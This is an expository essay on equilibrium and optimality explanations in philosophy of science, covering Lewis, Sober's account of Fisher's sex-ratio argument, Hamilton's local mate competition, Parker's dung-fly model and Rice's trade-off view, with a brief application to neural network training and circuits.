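# Optimality and equilibrium explanations: when an outcome can be explained without its causal history

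## What it means to explain an outcome without its history

An equilibrium explanation accounts for the state of a system by showing that the system would have reached that state from many different starting points. The simplest case is a ball in a bowl. Simon Fraser University's *3A40.22 Balls and Bowl* describes a classroom demonstration in which a ball released at the rim rolls back and forth until friction has taken all its energy. The ball then lies at the bottom. The shape of the bowl, gravity and friction explain why it lies there. The explanation doesn't need the point of release, because the ball would have ended at the bottom from any other point on the rim or lower down the side.

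To explain why the ball took twelve seconds to settle, however, we need to know how high it started and how fast it was moving. A ball shoved from the rim has more energy to lose than one released just above the bottom, so it takes longer to settle.

Since at least 1983, when Elliott Sober wrote about the even ratio of males to females, philosophers have disagreed about what sort of explanation the bottom of the bowl provides, and in particular whether it cites causes. Their examples come mostly from biology and physics. The same disagreement now bears on neural networks, because researchers can sometimes derive what a trained network should contain without following its training.

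### Histories, trajectories and equilibria

The *explanandum* is the fact that needs explaining, and one has to state it precisely enough to name the alternative. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went there because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped bring him to Melbourne, but it doesn't answer the question, since it would have helped bring him to the other places too. Similarly, "why is the ball at the bottom rather than partway up the side?" and "why did it settle after twelve seconds rather than eight?" have different explananda, even though both questions concern the same roll of the same ball.

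The *causal history* of an outcome is the network of events that produced it. Lewis's example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has causes of its own, reaching back as far as the birth of the driver's grandmother. One cause can also contribute by several routes, as the driver's recklessness does through both the drinking and the bald tire. A *trajectory* is only the sequence of states that a system passes through. For the ball, it is the position and velocity at each moment from release to rest. The hand that let go of the ball is part of the causal history but not the trajectory.

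A system is in *equilibrium* when it stays as it is unless something disturbs it. The equilibrium is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small push, and *unstable* if a small push sends the system further away. Rutgers' *Equilibrium*, another classroom demonstration, shows both with a ball and a curved mirror. The ball returns to the middle of the mirror when the hollow side faces up, and rolls off when the mirror is upside down. Only stable equilibria help explain why a system ended where it did, since a ball will hardly ever come to rest on top of a dome by itself.

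Stable equilibria, to which a system returns after a small push, can differ in how far away the system can start and still reach them. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, follows Sober in distinguishing *global* equilibria, which a system reaches from any starting conditions, from *local* ones, which it reaches only from a limited range. The set of starting states that lead to an equilibrium is its *basin of attraction*. Suppose the bowl has two hollows with a ridge between them, each with its own basin. To explain why the ball lies in the left hollow rather than the right, one must say that it started in the left basin (counting its speed as well as its position), but not where in that basin. The smaller the basin, the more an explanation has to specify about the start, so independence from history comes in degrees. At the extreme, Pendergraft notes, the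 range shrinks to the actual starting conditions.

Many outcomes depend on their causal history. *Equilibrium reasoning* (2008) gives the example of a fly ball in baseball. The collision of bat and ball determines where it lands, and if a bird or an updraft disturbs its flight, it lands somewhere else. A steady outcome is also not always the result of an equilibrium. The elevators in a busy office building may mostly carry ten people only because ten is all that will fit and there is always a queue; no process restores the number when it drifts. And a system may have an equilibrium but never reach it. A marble on a rotating dinner plate keeps rolling because the plate moves too fast for the marble to settle at the lowest point.

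In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik explains why the coffee on a desk is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit by saying that the office is at 70 degrees and the coffee has been sitting there for hours. A longer explanation would start with eight ounces of coffee at 170 degrees four hours ago and work out the heat lost through evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation. Potochnik thinks the short explanation is at least sometimes better, because it also covers yesterday's cold tea, which warmed up to the same temperature. But the short explanation still includes one fact about the past, that the coffee has been there for hours, and it fails without that fact because coffee poured a minute ago in the same office is hot. An equilibrium explanation can leave out how the system reached equilibrium, but it depends on the system having had enough time to do so.

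### Prediction without explanation

The short answer about the coffee is an inference from the temperature of the room and the length of the wait to the temperature of the drink. But a sound inference to a fact does not always explain it. The standard example is a flagpole and its shadow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents as an objection to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel held that an explanation is a valid argument from true premises to the fact being explained, and that at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs.

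Let *h* be the height of the pole, *s* the length of the shadow on level ground, and θ the angle of the sun above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

*h* = *s* × tan θ.

If the sun is at 30 degrees and a pole's shadow is 20 meters long, the pole must be about 11.5 meters high. Anyone who knows the sun's angle and measures the shadow can therefore correctly predict the pole's height. But the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. To explain that, one would need to know why someone ordered a pole of that height. The pole's height and the sun's angle do explain the length of the shadow, though the equation is the same. Hempel's conditions for explanation are met in both directions, so they cannot be enough.

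Wesley Salmon, among others, concluded that explanation runs from cause to effect, so the pole explains the shadow and not the reverse. Potochnik attributes the rise of causal accounts of explanation partly to the wide acceptance of this asymmetry. If equilibrium explanations do not work by citing causes, anyone who uses them needs some other way to rule out explaining the pole by its shadow.

### Lewis's thesis

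In the most quoted statement of the causal view, Lewis wrote that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." He meant this to apply to every particular event, and he argued that such events have no non-causal explanations.

Lewis took "some information" very broadly. An explanation can name a cause or trace a sequence of causes, but it can also describe the history abstractly, for example as a case of negative feedback, without specifying what does the damping. Negative information counts too. If a CIA man just happened to be in the room when His Excellency dropped dead, "coincidence" is an explanation because it rules out a plot. Lewis also allowed "we have lungs because they keep us alive". He took this to mean that lungs were produced by a kind of process that tends to produce life-sustaining organs, which one can assert without deciding whether the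 process was evolution or creation.

The hardest case Lewis considered is a beam of light that enters a block of uneven glass at A, passes through C, and leaves at B. The proposed explanation for its passing through C is that C lies on the path from A to B that takes the least time, and by Fermat's principle light follows that path. This explanation looks non-causal, since which path is quickest depends partly on the glass beyond C, and glass that the light has not yet reached cannot have steered it to C. Lewis doubted that the principle explains why the light passes through C. He argued that if it does, that is because anyone who understands the principle also knows that the glass bends the beam point by point along the way, and can infer from the principle something about the glass that the beam had already crossed.

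Lewis's thesis is so broad that the ball in the bowl hardly threatens it. Showing that every route leads down tells us something about the route the ball took. The ball is a harder case for a stricter version, which Pendergraft formulates in order to revise it. On that version, an explanation must specify some of the actual causal processes behind the event, but the explanation of the ball's resting place fits many different paths equally well. Much of the dispute is therefore about how unspecific information can be and still count as causal. A defender of Lewis may win that argument but be left with a thesis that excludes very little.

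Another way to keep the explanation causal does not rely on the history at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, interventionists such as James Woodward count a factor as a cause if changing it would change the outcome, and they take the question to be why this equilibrium holds rather than another. If the bowl is tilted, the ball comes to rest in a different place, so the tilt is a cause of where it rests, whatever path the ball takes. Reutlinger and Saatsi (2017), in *Scientific Explanation Beyond Causation*, describe a near-consensus in favor of causal accounts that had come under growing pressure over the previous decade or so. Some philosophers respond as Lewis did, by finding causal information in every apparent exception. Others accept non-causal explanations but disagree about whether these need their own theory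 or share a common core with causal ones.

Lewis extended his thesis from single events to kinds of event. To explain why struck matches light, rather than why this match lit, is to give information about what all the histories of lighting matches have in common. Often only the last stretches of these histories are alike, and much the same is true when balls released from different points settle at the bottom of a bowl.

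### Neural networks and their training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. It then passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. In a network built to choose among answers, the last layer produces a score for each possible answer.

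Engineers do not choose the weights one by one. They choose a *loss function*, which measures the network's errors on a set of examples as a single number, larger when the errors are worse. Then they start from random weights, the *initialization*, and let a computer reduce the loss step by step. The usual method is *gradient descent*. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the downhill direction:

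*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) − η∇*L*(*w*(*t*)).

*w*(*t*) is the list of weights at step *t*, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the list of slopes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. In practice the computer usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples, so the order of the examples is random as well as the initialization. Engineers often add *regularization*, a term in the loss that penalizes large weights, for instance a constant times the sum of their squares. If two networks have equal errors, the one with smaller weights then has the lower total loss.

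The terms used for the bowl also apply to training a model. The weights are the position of the ball, and the loss is its height. The trajectory is the list of weights at each training step, and a basin of attraction is a set of initializations from which training ends in the same place. A bowl has one lowest point, but a loss function over millions of weights may have many low places, and training may stop before the weights settle in any of them.

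A *circuit* is the part of a trained network, including the arrangement of its weights, that carries out a given computation. Researchers usually look for circuits by analyzing a trained network. For some simple tasks, they can instead calculate from the loss and the regularization which arrangement of weights would score best. If the trained network turns out to contain the circuit they calculated, the calculation has predicted the circuit, but this leaves open whether it also explains the circuit.

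This case is closer to Lewis's beam of light than to the flagpole. The loss existed before the circuit, and its slopes moved the weights at every step. But gradient descent responds only to the slope at points the weights pass through, and a circuit is the best one partly because of the loss at points they never reached. A proof that a circuit has the lowest loss doesn't show whether training would have reached it from nearly any initialization or only from a few. If nearly any would do, the explanation can omit the initialization, as it could omit the ball's point of release. If only a few would, explaining why the network has this circuit rather than another requires knowing where it started. Asking why the circuit appeared at step 10,000 rather than step 2,000 is like asking about the ball's twelve seconds, and the answer depends on the training history.

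## Sober: showing that any route would have led to the same state

Many species have about as many males as females. In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why without describing the history of any of these species. Sober argued in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) that Fisher had explained the ratio without saying what caused it.

### Fisher's argument

If a generation of 40 males and 60 females produces 120 offspring, the males average 3 offspring each and the females average 2, because every offspring has a father and a mother. A mother with ten sons in this generation can therefore expect 30 grandchildren, while a mother with five sons and five daughters can expect 25, and one with ten daughters can expect 20. If children inherit a tendency to produce sons, the tendency spreads, because mothers who have it leave more grandchildren.

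As the tendency to have sons spreads, males become more common and its advantage shrinks. With 48 males and 52 females, a male averages 2.5 offspring and a female about 2.3. With 50 of each, both average 2.4, and a mother of ten can expect 24 grandchildren however many of the ten are sons. If males become the majority, mothers of daughters do better, and the ratio moves back toward even.

This result doesn't depend on who mates with whom. Even if one male fathered all 120 offspring, the 40 males would still average 3 each. Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, credits this point to Carl Düsing, who published an algebraic version of the argument in 1884. Darwin had come close in 1871, but Sober reads his version as assuming monogamy, so that any surplus males have no mate. Darwin withdrew the argument in 1874. Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of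 the sex ratio*, searched the record of Darwin's correspondence for the reason and found no clue.

What Fisher added was the cost of raising offspring. A mother has a limited amount of food and effort to spend, and if sons cost more than daughters, she gives up more than one daughter for each son. Let *C*₁ be the cost of a son and *C*₂ the cost of a daughter. If *m* males and *f* females produce *N* offspring, a son brings his mother *N*/*m* grandchildren on average, or *N*/(*mC*₁) for each unit she spends on him. A daughter brings *N*/(*fC*₂) per unit. A mother can gain by shifting her spending from one sex to the other unless these are equal, which happens when

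*mC*₁ = *fC*₂.

At equilibrium, then, the population spends as much on sons as on daughters. The share of sons, *r* = *m*/(*m* + *f*), follows from this. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, gives the formula, which comes from the biologist Eric Charnov:

*r* = *C*₂/(*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, *r*, the proportion of males, is one half. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, *r* is one third. A generation of 30 males and 60 females shows why one third is stable. If they produce 120 offspring, the males average 4 each and the females 2. A son therefore produces twice as many grandchildren as a daughter but also takes twice the resources to raise, so mothers gain nothing by changing the mix.

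In *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, Sober applies the same reasoning to humans. More boys than girls die before birth and in childhood, so the average boy receives less parental investment than the average girl. If parents invest equally in sons and daughters overall, slightly more boys than girls should be born. This is what we observe, although how well the human data support Fisher's account in detail is disputed.

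### The argument from disjunction

Sober's concern was with how little all this tells us about the past. The argument can be set out in steps, using the passages quoted by Pendergraft and by Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*:

1. A causal explanation of today's even ratio would describe an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it from there to its present state.
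2. Fisher's account describes no earlier state. It supports a set of conditional statements instead. If the population had been 20 percent male in some distant year, the ratio would be even today; if it had been 70 percent male, the ratio would also be even today; and so on for every starting ratio except all males or all females.
3. What follows about the actual past is only a disjunction, a string of possibilities joined by "or". Males were once rare and became more common, or they were once too common and became rarer, and each of these covers many different histories.
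4. We can know that a disjunction is true without knowing which part of it is true. As Sober put it, in a line Pendergraft quotes, "disjunctions of causal scenarios will sometimes fail to say what the cause is."
5. Fisher's account nevertheless explains why the ratio is even.
6. So an explanation does not have to say what the cause was.

A disjunction of possible causes doesn't usually explain an outcome. An engineer who knows only that a bridge fell because of rust, an overload or a flood can't explain why it fell. Rust, overloads and floods bring down bridges in different ways, whereas every starting sex ratio leads to an even one for the same reason: members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. That reason explains the even ratio, and the disjunction of starting ratios only specifies which pasts are compatible with it.

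This makes the conclusion harder to assess, because a critic can say that the advantage of the rarer sex is itself a cause. Sober's wording leaves some room for this objection. In a passage that Pendergraft quotes, Sober describes us as "in one natural sense, ignorant of the event's cause", meaning ignorant of the actual forces and initial conditions. In that sense the argument seems right, since someone who understands Fisher's account perfectly may not know whether the population used to have too many males or too few. It is much less clear that the argument shows the explanation cites no causes at all. Skow holds that the cause is that the ratio was never all male or all female, and Pendergraft and the philosopher Michael Strevens also find causal information in such explanations.

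The argument also depends on what is being explained. Fisher explains why a population has equal numbers of males and females rather than, say, twice as many females, but not how sons and daughters are distributed among families. At an even ratio, a mother of ten sons does no better or worse than a mother of five sons and five daughters, so the population could consist of mixed families or of all-male and all-female ones. Both kinds of population exist. Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, describes fungus gnats in which some females produce almost only sons and others almost only daughters. The two kinds of female are equally common, so the overall ratio is still one half. Fisher's argument doesn't explain why these gnats have single-sex broods when most animals don't. That explanation would need more information, which may include how the gnats' unusual way of determining sex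 evolved.

### From global to local equilibria

Sober used a diagram of a population with two traits, A and B, to show when an explanation can leave out the starting point. The horizontal axis is the share of the population with trait A, and the vertical axis is fitness, here the expected number of offspring. Each trait has a line, and each is fitter than the other when it is rare, so the lines cross. At the crossing point, which Sober labels E, the traits are equally fit and their shares stop changing.

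As a made-up example, let *p* be the share of A, and suppose that individuals with A average 3 − 2*p* offspring, those with B average 1 + 2*p*, and offspring have the same trait as their parent. Both traits average 2 offspring when *p* = ½. If A starts at 20 percent, its share over the next four generations is about 32, 40, 45 and 47 percent. If it starts at 90 percent, its share falls to about 79, 68, 59 and 55 percent. After enough generations, both populations would be so close to 50 percent that nobody could tell from the shares of A and B where each had started.

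The exceptions are at the ends of the lines. If the whole population has A, it stays that way, however fit B would be, because no individuals with B are there to reproduce. The same is true if the whole population has B. Sober calls these *absorbing states*, because the forces in the model can't move a population out of them. Mutation or immigration could, but the model includes neither. So even here, explaining why the population is at E requires one fact about its past, that both traits were present.

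If we swap the two lines, so that each trait is fitter when it is common, E is still an equilibrium but no longer a stable one. A population with slightly less than 50 percent A loses A altogether, and one with slightly more loses B. To explain why a population is now entirely B, we have to say that A started below 50 percent, but not whether it started at 10 percent or 40.

These two cases lie at different points on Sober's continuum from global to local equilibria. As with the two hollows in the bowl, an explanation needs only enough information about the start to rule out the other places where the system could have ended up. In the diagram, this amount depends only on the two lines, so we can work it out without knowing where the population actually started.

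The continuum measures information about the starting state, but an explanation may need other facts about the past. One is how long the process has been running, as with the coffee. After a single generation, the two populations in the example have 32 and 79 percent A, and they differ only because they started in different states. Another such fact is whether the conditions stayed the same. If A was favored only when common until ten generations ago, a population may have lost one of the traits before the present lines applied, and they won't bring it back.

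### When the conditions fail

Sober treats Fisher's model as an if/then statement: any population that meets its conditions must evolve an even sex ratio. To explain a particular population's ratio, we need both the model and the fact that the population met those conditions for long enough. The main conditions are that mating is random across a large population and that parents differ in their mix of sons and daughters in a way their offspring inherit.

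Without heritable differences, selection can't change the sex ratio. If every mother produces 40 percent sons, the ratio stays at 40 percent, even though any mother who produced more sons would have more grandchildren. The same happens if mothers differ but their children don't inherit the difference. In both cases the ratio is explained entirely by whatever originally set it at 40 percent, which is the history that Fisher could ignore.

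Population size matters because of chance. In a small population, the only mothers with a tendency to produce the rarer sex may die young without passing it on. Rice notes that models of this kind usually assume an infinite population, which rules out such accidents.

Hamilton worked out what happens when mating isn't random. In his model, a fixed number of females, *n*, lay their eggs on a host such as an insect larva. The offspring mate with one another where they hatch, and only the mated daughters leave to find new hosts. A mother's sons therefore compete for mates largely with their own brothers, so extra sons take many of their matings from those brothers rather than from males across the whole population, as they would under Fisher's conditions.

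Sober gives an example with two females to a host. An "Even" mother has five sons and five daughters, and a "Biased" mother has one son and nine daughters. Suppose that every daughter later has ten offspring, and count as a mother's grandchildren both those her daughters bear and those her sons father. The totals then depend on who shares the host:

| | Sharing with an Even mother | Sharing with a Biased mother |
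|---|---|---|
| Even mother | 100 | 167 |
| Biased mother | 113 | 180 |

When an Even mother and a Biased mother share a host, the Even mother does better, by 167 to 113. But whichever companion a mother has, she does better being Biased than Even, so the Biased trait spreads and an even ratio is no longer stable.

Hamilton's formula for the share of sons that no other share can beat is

(*n* − 1)/2*n*.

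With two females to a host, the formula gives one quarter, and with ten it gives 45 percent. As *n* grows, the value approaches one half, which is Fisher's result. With a single female, the value is zero, which Hamilton takes to mean that she should produce only enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

Hamilton reports that in the bark beetle *Poecilips gedeanus*, which he groups with the beetles that mate before leaving the place where they grew up, only 21 of 196 reared beetles were male. In *Carposinus perakensis*, from the same tribe, young adults leave directly and probably mate in the female's new gallery, and 26 of 58 were male. Other bark beetles also mate after dispersing, but one male attracts several females. Their sex ratio is still generally even, although many males die without mating. Fisher's argument predicts this because it depends on average numbers of offspring, not on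 how evenly the males share the females.

In these cases the equilibrium differs from Fisher's, and the explanation can still leave out how a species reached it. It must include how the species mates, but not whether its ancestors had more males or fewer.

A change in the genetics can remove the equilibrium. Fisher's argument counts grandchildren through sons and daughters alike, but in species where males have an X and a Y chromosome, a gene on the Y passes only from father to son. Hamilton considered a mutant Y whose sperm always fertilize the egg ahead of sperm carrying an X. A male with this mutant has only sons, all of whom carry it. Under random mating the mutant spreads, even as females become scarce and the population shrinks. Hamilton calculated that if each female had two offspring, one mutant among a thousand males would bring the expected number of females below one by the fifteenth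 generation.

A second mutation, on another chromosome, could save the population by disabling the mutant Y. It would spread for Fisher's reason, since it would bring back daughters when females were rare. Hamilton thought something like this had probably happened in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, in which crosses between strains sometimes produce all-male broods. Whether a population with such a Y survives may depend on whether the second mutation appears in time, which we could not predict from the population's sex ratio before the first mutation.

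## Rice: optimality models explain through trade-offs, not causes

Male yellow dung flies copulate for about 36 minutes on average. In 1978 the biologist G. A. Parker tried to explain this by calculating how long a male should copulate to fertilize eggs at the highest rate, and got 41 minutes. Like Fisher's account of the sex ratio, the calculation doesn't describe any earlier generation. Sober concluded from Fisher's case that an explanation needn't identify the cause. Rice goes further and argues that a trade-off between ways of spending time explains the flies' behavior, and that a trade-off isn't a cause.

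### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model finds which of the available options scores best on some quantity. In Rice's account, the *strategy set* is the range of options, which for the dung flies is all possible copulation times. The *currency* is the measure of how good an option is. Ideally this would be fitness, but biologists usually choose something easier to measure, such as energy intake or, in Parker's case, the rate at which a male fertilizes eggs. The *optimization criterion* determines whether the best option has the most or the least of the currency. The *objective function* gives each option its score, and has to reflect both the *constraints*, which are limits on what is possible, and the trade-offs, where more of one good thing means less of another. A bridge designer, for example, is constrained by a budget and has to trade width against weight and cost.

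These parts are enough to calculate the best option, but Rice points out that showing that an option is best doesn't explain why anyone has it. The best time for a commuter to leave home may be 7:10, but the commuter may leave then only because a neighbor offers a lift at that time. An explanation also needs an *optimization assumption*, a reason to expect the system to end up with the best option. In biology, the assumption is usually that natural selection favors individuals who score higher on the currency, and that nothing else, such as chance or the way genes work, prevents the population from reaching that option. When an option's score depends on what others are doing, as with the sex ratio, the stable state may not maximize the currency, so the assumption is instead that selection leads to the stable state.

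### Parker's dung flies

A female dung fly mates with more than one male. Parker found by experiment that when two males mate with her, the second fertilizes about 80 percent of the eggs. A male therefore guards the female after copulating, and then searches for another. Searching and guarding take 156 minutes on average, so if copulation lasts *c* minutes, the cycle lasts 156 + *c*. A male who copulates longer fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds fewer eggs than the one before and delays his next mating.

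Parker plotted eggs fertilized against total time. The slope of a line from the start of the cycle to any point on the curve is the number of eggs fertilized per minute. The steepest such line meets the curve at *c* = 41.

A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose that the eggs a male fertilizes, as a share of the most he could fertilize in one mating, are

1 − exp(−*kc*),

with *k* = 0.0635 per minute. This curve is only an illustration, and the value of *k* is chosen to make the answer 41. The rate to maximize is

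*R*(*c*) = (1 − exp(−*kc*))/(156 + *c*).

Setting the slope of *R* to zero gives

*k* exp(−*kc*) = (1 − exp(−*kc*))/(156 + *c*).

The left side is what a male gains from one more minute with this female, and the right side is his average gain per minute over the whole cycle. He should leave when the gain from another minute has fallen to that average. After 20 minutes, another minute would add about 1.8 percent of the maximum, while the average is 0.4 percent, so he should stay. At 41 minutes both are about 0.47 percent, so he should leave.

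If females were easier to find and searching and guarding took only 80 minutes, the same curve would put the optimum at about 33 minutes. The male has less to gain by staying because the next female is closer. The table gives the rates for four copulation times:

| Minutes copulating | Share of maximum fertilized | Rate per hour, 156 minutes of search and guarding | Rate per hour, 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
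| 20 | 72% | 24.5% | 43.2% |
| 33 | 88% | 27.8% | 46.6% |
| 41 | 93% | 28.2% | 45.9% |
| 60 | 98% | 27.2% | 41.9% |

The rates change little near the optimum. On this curve, copulating for 36 minutes instead of 41 lowers a male's rate by only about half a percent, and any time between 30 and 55 minutes gives a rate within 3 percent of the maximum. If the real curve is similarly flat, selection would act only weakly on males close to the optimum, so it might take a long time to remove the small discrepancy of five minutes.

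The calculation becomes an explanation only if we assume that males who fertilize eggs faster leave more offspring, and that those offspring copulate for about as long as their fathers did.

### What the match between 41 and 36 shows

Before Rice, several philosophers had read optimality models as "censored" causal explanations, which describe one part of the causal process, natural selection, and leave out the rest, such as genetics. Sober defended this view with the biologist Steven Orzack, and Potochnik later developed it. Orzack and Sober counted selection as a sufficient explanation of a trait if adding other factors would not significantly improve the model's predictions.

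Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, objects that a model can predict the right number for the wrong reasons. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* presents an optimality model different from Parker's, in which males do as well as they can over each day, and their best choice depends on their remaining sperm, how often they meet females and the time of day. The model predicts that larger and better-fed males copulate for longer. If both models predicted an average of 36 minutes, we couldn't tell from the average whether sperm reserves matter. We would have to compare individual males or measure the costs and benefits directly. Parker did measure them, and this supports his explanation more than the closeness of his predicted 41 minutes to the observed 36 does.

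Defenders of the censored view also argued that leaving out causes makes a model more general. Rice answers that generality depends on how precisely a model specifies the factors it includes, not on how many it includes. Suppose one model includes only selection but fixes the search time at exactly 156 minutes, and another adds a genetic factor but allows any search time. The second may apply to more populations, real and possible, even though it includes more causes.

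These two objections don't settle whether the models describe causes, since an incomplete causal model can also be accurate and general. A third objection addresses this question. We would expect an optimality model that described selection but omitted genetics to describe how selection changed the population, but Parker's model contains no generations or changing frequencies. Rice concludes that it leaves out the whole step-by-step process, including selection, and gives a different kind of information. In *Moving Beyond Causes* he supports this conclusion with arguments about equilibrium, idealization and trade-offs.

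### If the route makes no difference

Strevens holds that even an equilibrium explanation contains some information about the actual history, namely that the ball started somewhere on the rim of the basin and took one of the paths down from there. Rice grants this but denies that this information is why the explanation works. If it were, adding more of the history should make the explanation better. But learning that the flies' ancestors copulated for 20 minutes wouldn't help us understand why flies now copulate for 36, if populations that started at 60 would also have ended up at 36. And an explanation that included the 20 minutes would no longer cover those other populations.

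This is a good argument against requiring an explanation to trace the actual history, but it is less effective against Woodward's interventionist account. Rice quotes Woodward as saying that a good explanation should leave out factors whose changes make no difference to the outcome. An interventionist would therefore also leave out the ancestral 20 minutes, but would keep the search time, because a different search time would have led to a different result from any starting point.

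Rice developed his view in a 2021 book, *Leveraging Distortions*. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh objected that an equilibrium explanation is still causal because it tells us that all the possible causal sequences produce the same outcome. In a reply to critics with the same title as the book, Rice (2022) answers that this information is there to show that the particular causes don't matter. He adds that some causal information doesn't make an explanation causal, just as some mathematics doesn't make it noncausal. He classifies an explanation by whether the main features on which the outcome depends are causes. This standard seems reasonable, but under it the irrelevance of the particular causal route can't settle whether an explanation is causal. We also have to know whether the trade-off and the search time are causes.

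### If the model misdescribes the causes

Optimality models are full of assumptions that nobody believes. Rice lists six:

1. The curves are perfectly smooth.
2. The strategy set includes options that no animal may ever have tried.
3. Selection maximizes the currency, although in reality it also responds to other things.
4. Offspring inherit their parents' strategies perfectly.
5. The pressures of selection never change.
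6. The population is infinite.

A defender of causal explanation can accept false assumptions about things that make no difference. But inheritance and population size do make a difference to evolution, as they did in the case of the sex ratio. Rice also argues that we can't remove the false assumptions about them, because we can't derive the equilibrium without them. He thinks that together these assumptions leave the model with little or no accurate information about causes.

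One difficulty for this argument is that it applies equally to trade-offs. Rice requires an optimality model to represent the important constraints and trade-offs at least as accurately as the context demands. Parker's model represents the diminishing return to copulation as a smooth curve, and Rice's first example of a misdescribed cause is also a smooth curve. If Parker's curve is accurate enough to represent the trade-off, it is hard to see why it isn't accurate enough to represent the causal effect of copulation on fertilization.

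The infinite population is a better example, since no real population is even roughly infinite. But this assumption removes chance from the model, and how much harm that does depends on the size of the real population. In a large population, chance may move the average copulation time only slightly away from the optimum, so we can still expect the population to end up close to it, though we can't deduce exactly where. In a small population, chance could outweigh a half-percent advantage, and the assumption would then undermine Rice's explanation as well as a causal one. The harm done by assuming constant selection also depends on the real conditions. If the availability of females changed faster than the flies could evolve, an optimum calculated from today's search time would not explain today's behavior.

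Another response is that Rice expects too much detail from a description of causes. In *Leveraging Distortions*, a review of the book, Andersen complains that philosophers tie causation too closely to microphysical details and therefore treat abstraction as if it removed causes. But an abstract description can pick out a causal structure that very different systems share. Rice anticipates part of this objection by claiming that the models also misdescribe large-scale causes. That claim is difficult to maintain for the 156 minutes, a large-scale quantity that Parker measured.

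### Whether a trade-off can be a cause

Rice's case therefore has to depend mostly on the argument from trade-offs. Rice introduces it with lapwings, birds that walk a few paces, stop to look for insects, and walk on. A longer walk takes the bird to ground it hasn't already searched, but uses more energy. If *B*(*x*) is the average energy gained after moving a distance *x*, and *C*(*x*) is the average energy spent, the best distance is the one that maximizes *B*(*x*) − *C*(*x*). Rice observes that neither the chance of searching the same ground twice nor the energy cost of walking causes the other. The trade-off between them is also not an event, and on Lewis's account only events can belong to a causal history.

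Rice also notes that the model represents everything as holding at the same time. Parker's 41 minutes is the point where a line is steepest, and the flies need never have passed through any other point on the curve. The graph leaves out temporal order, but the process it describes can still have one. The equation that relates a flagpole to its shadow doesn't include time either, yet it describes a case in which the pole and the sun cause the shadow. In the dung flies, the search times of earlier generations came before the copulation time of the present one, so if they affected it, the cause preceded the effect as usual.

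Rice's last argument is about interventions. Interventionists require that we could, in principle, change a cause independently of the other causes. Rice doubts that anyone could do this to Parker's trade-off, because it would mean changing the principle that time spent on one task can't be spent on another, and it isn't clear what that would look like.

He is right about the principle. But the optimum also depends on the 156 minutes spent searching and guarding, and that is easy to imagine changing. An experimenter could release extra females near the dung, generation after generation, until searching and guarding took 80 minutes. If the illustrative curve is right and doesn't change, the flies should evolve toward copulating for 33 minutes.

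Woodward's definition tells us whether this would count as an intervention. As Khalifa, Doble and Millson, in *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism*, quote it, an intervention on a factor must

- cause that factor to change;
- override the factor's usual causes;
- affect the outcome only through that factor;
- be statistically independent of other causes of the outcome.

Releasing females could break the third rule. If all the extra females were virgins, males mating with them would face no sperm from earlier rivals, so the benefit of each minute would change along with the search time. The experimenter would have to keep the same mix of virgin and mated females. Males that mate more often might also run short of sperm, which could make the new average differ from 33 minutes. That shortage wouldn't break the rule, because it would result from the shorter search.

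Rice has a more general worry about such experiments. Fitness depends on many interacting causes, and he thinks that factors look separable in the model only because the idealizations have removed the interactions. Holding the fertilization curve fixed in a calculation doesn't show that the real curve would stay fixed. Whether it would is an empirical question about dung flies. A clean experiment would be difficult, but that is true for almost any influence on evolution, and it doesn't make the search time noncausal.

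Kruger (2017), in *A Principled Reason to Prefer Causal Explanation in the Sciences*, gives two conditions from Woodward under which an intervention isn't possible even in principle. Either no process could conceivably bring it about, or we have no basis for separating its effects from those of the other changes that come with it. Making one minute count as two meets the first condition, so it isn't a possible intervention. Shortening the search seems to meet neither. Parker's explanation therefore relies on a principle that nobody could change, along with some quantities that can be changed.

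Whether to call the explanation causal then depends on the contrast. Flies copulate for about 41 minutes rather than 33 because finding and guarding females takes 156 minutes rather than 80, which is a causal explanation. The time needed to find the next female affects how long a male should stay with the current one because he can't do both at once, and this doesn't look like a cause. Rice comes close to this position in a note in the 2012 paper, leaving open whether optimality explanations are completely noncausal or only contain essential noncausal information.

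Kruger treats the dung flies as a case that may have both a causal and a noncausal explanation, and prefers the causal one because evidence can support it. Kruger argues that if a phenomenon follows with mathematical necessity, the explanation was never at risk of being refuted, so observing the phenomenon doesn't confirm it. This doesn't seem right for Parker's model. Parker could have found that flies copulate for 10 minutes or 90, and this would have counted against the model whether or not we call the trade-off a cause. The mathematics guarantees that 41 minutes follows from the curve and the search time, but not that the curve is accurate or that selection has brought the flies to the optimum.

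### Explaining without interventions

If an optimality model doesn't describe causes, we need some other reason to think it explains anything. Târziu (2019) argues in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism* that Rice's 2012 paper gives no such reason. The causal view counted these models as explanations because it took them to describe causes. Rice denied that they describe causes but still counted them as explanations, when the natural conclusion was that they don't explain.

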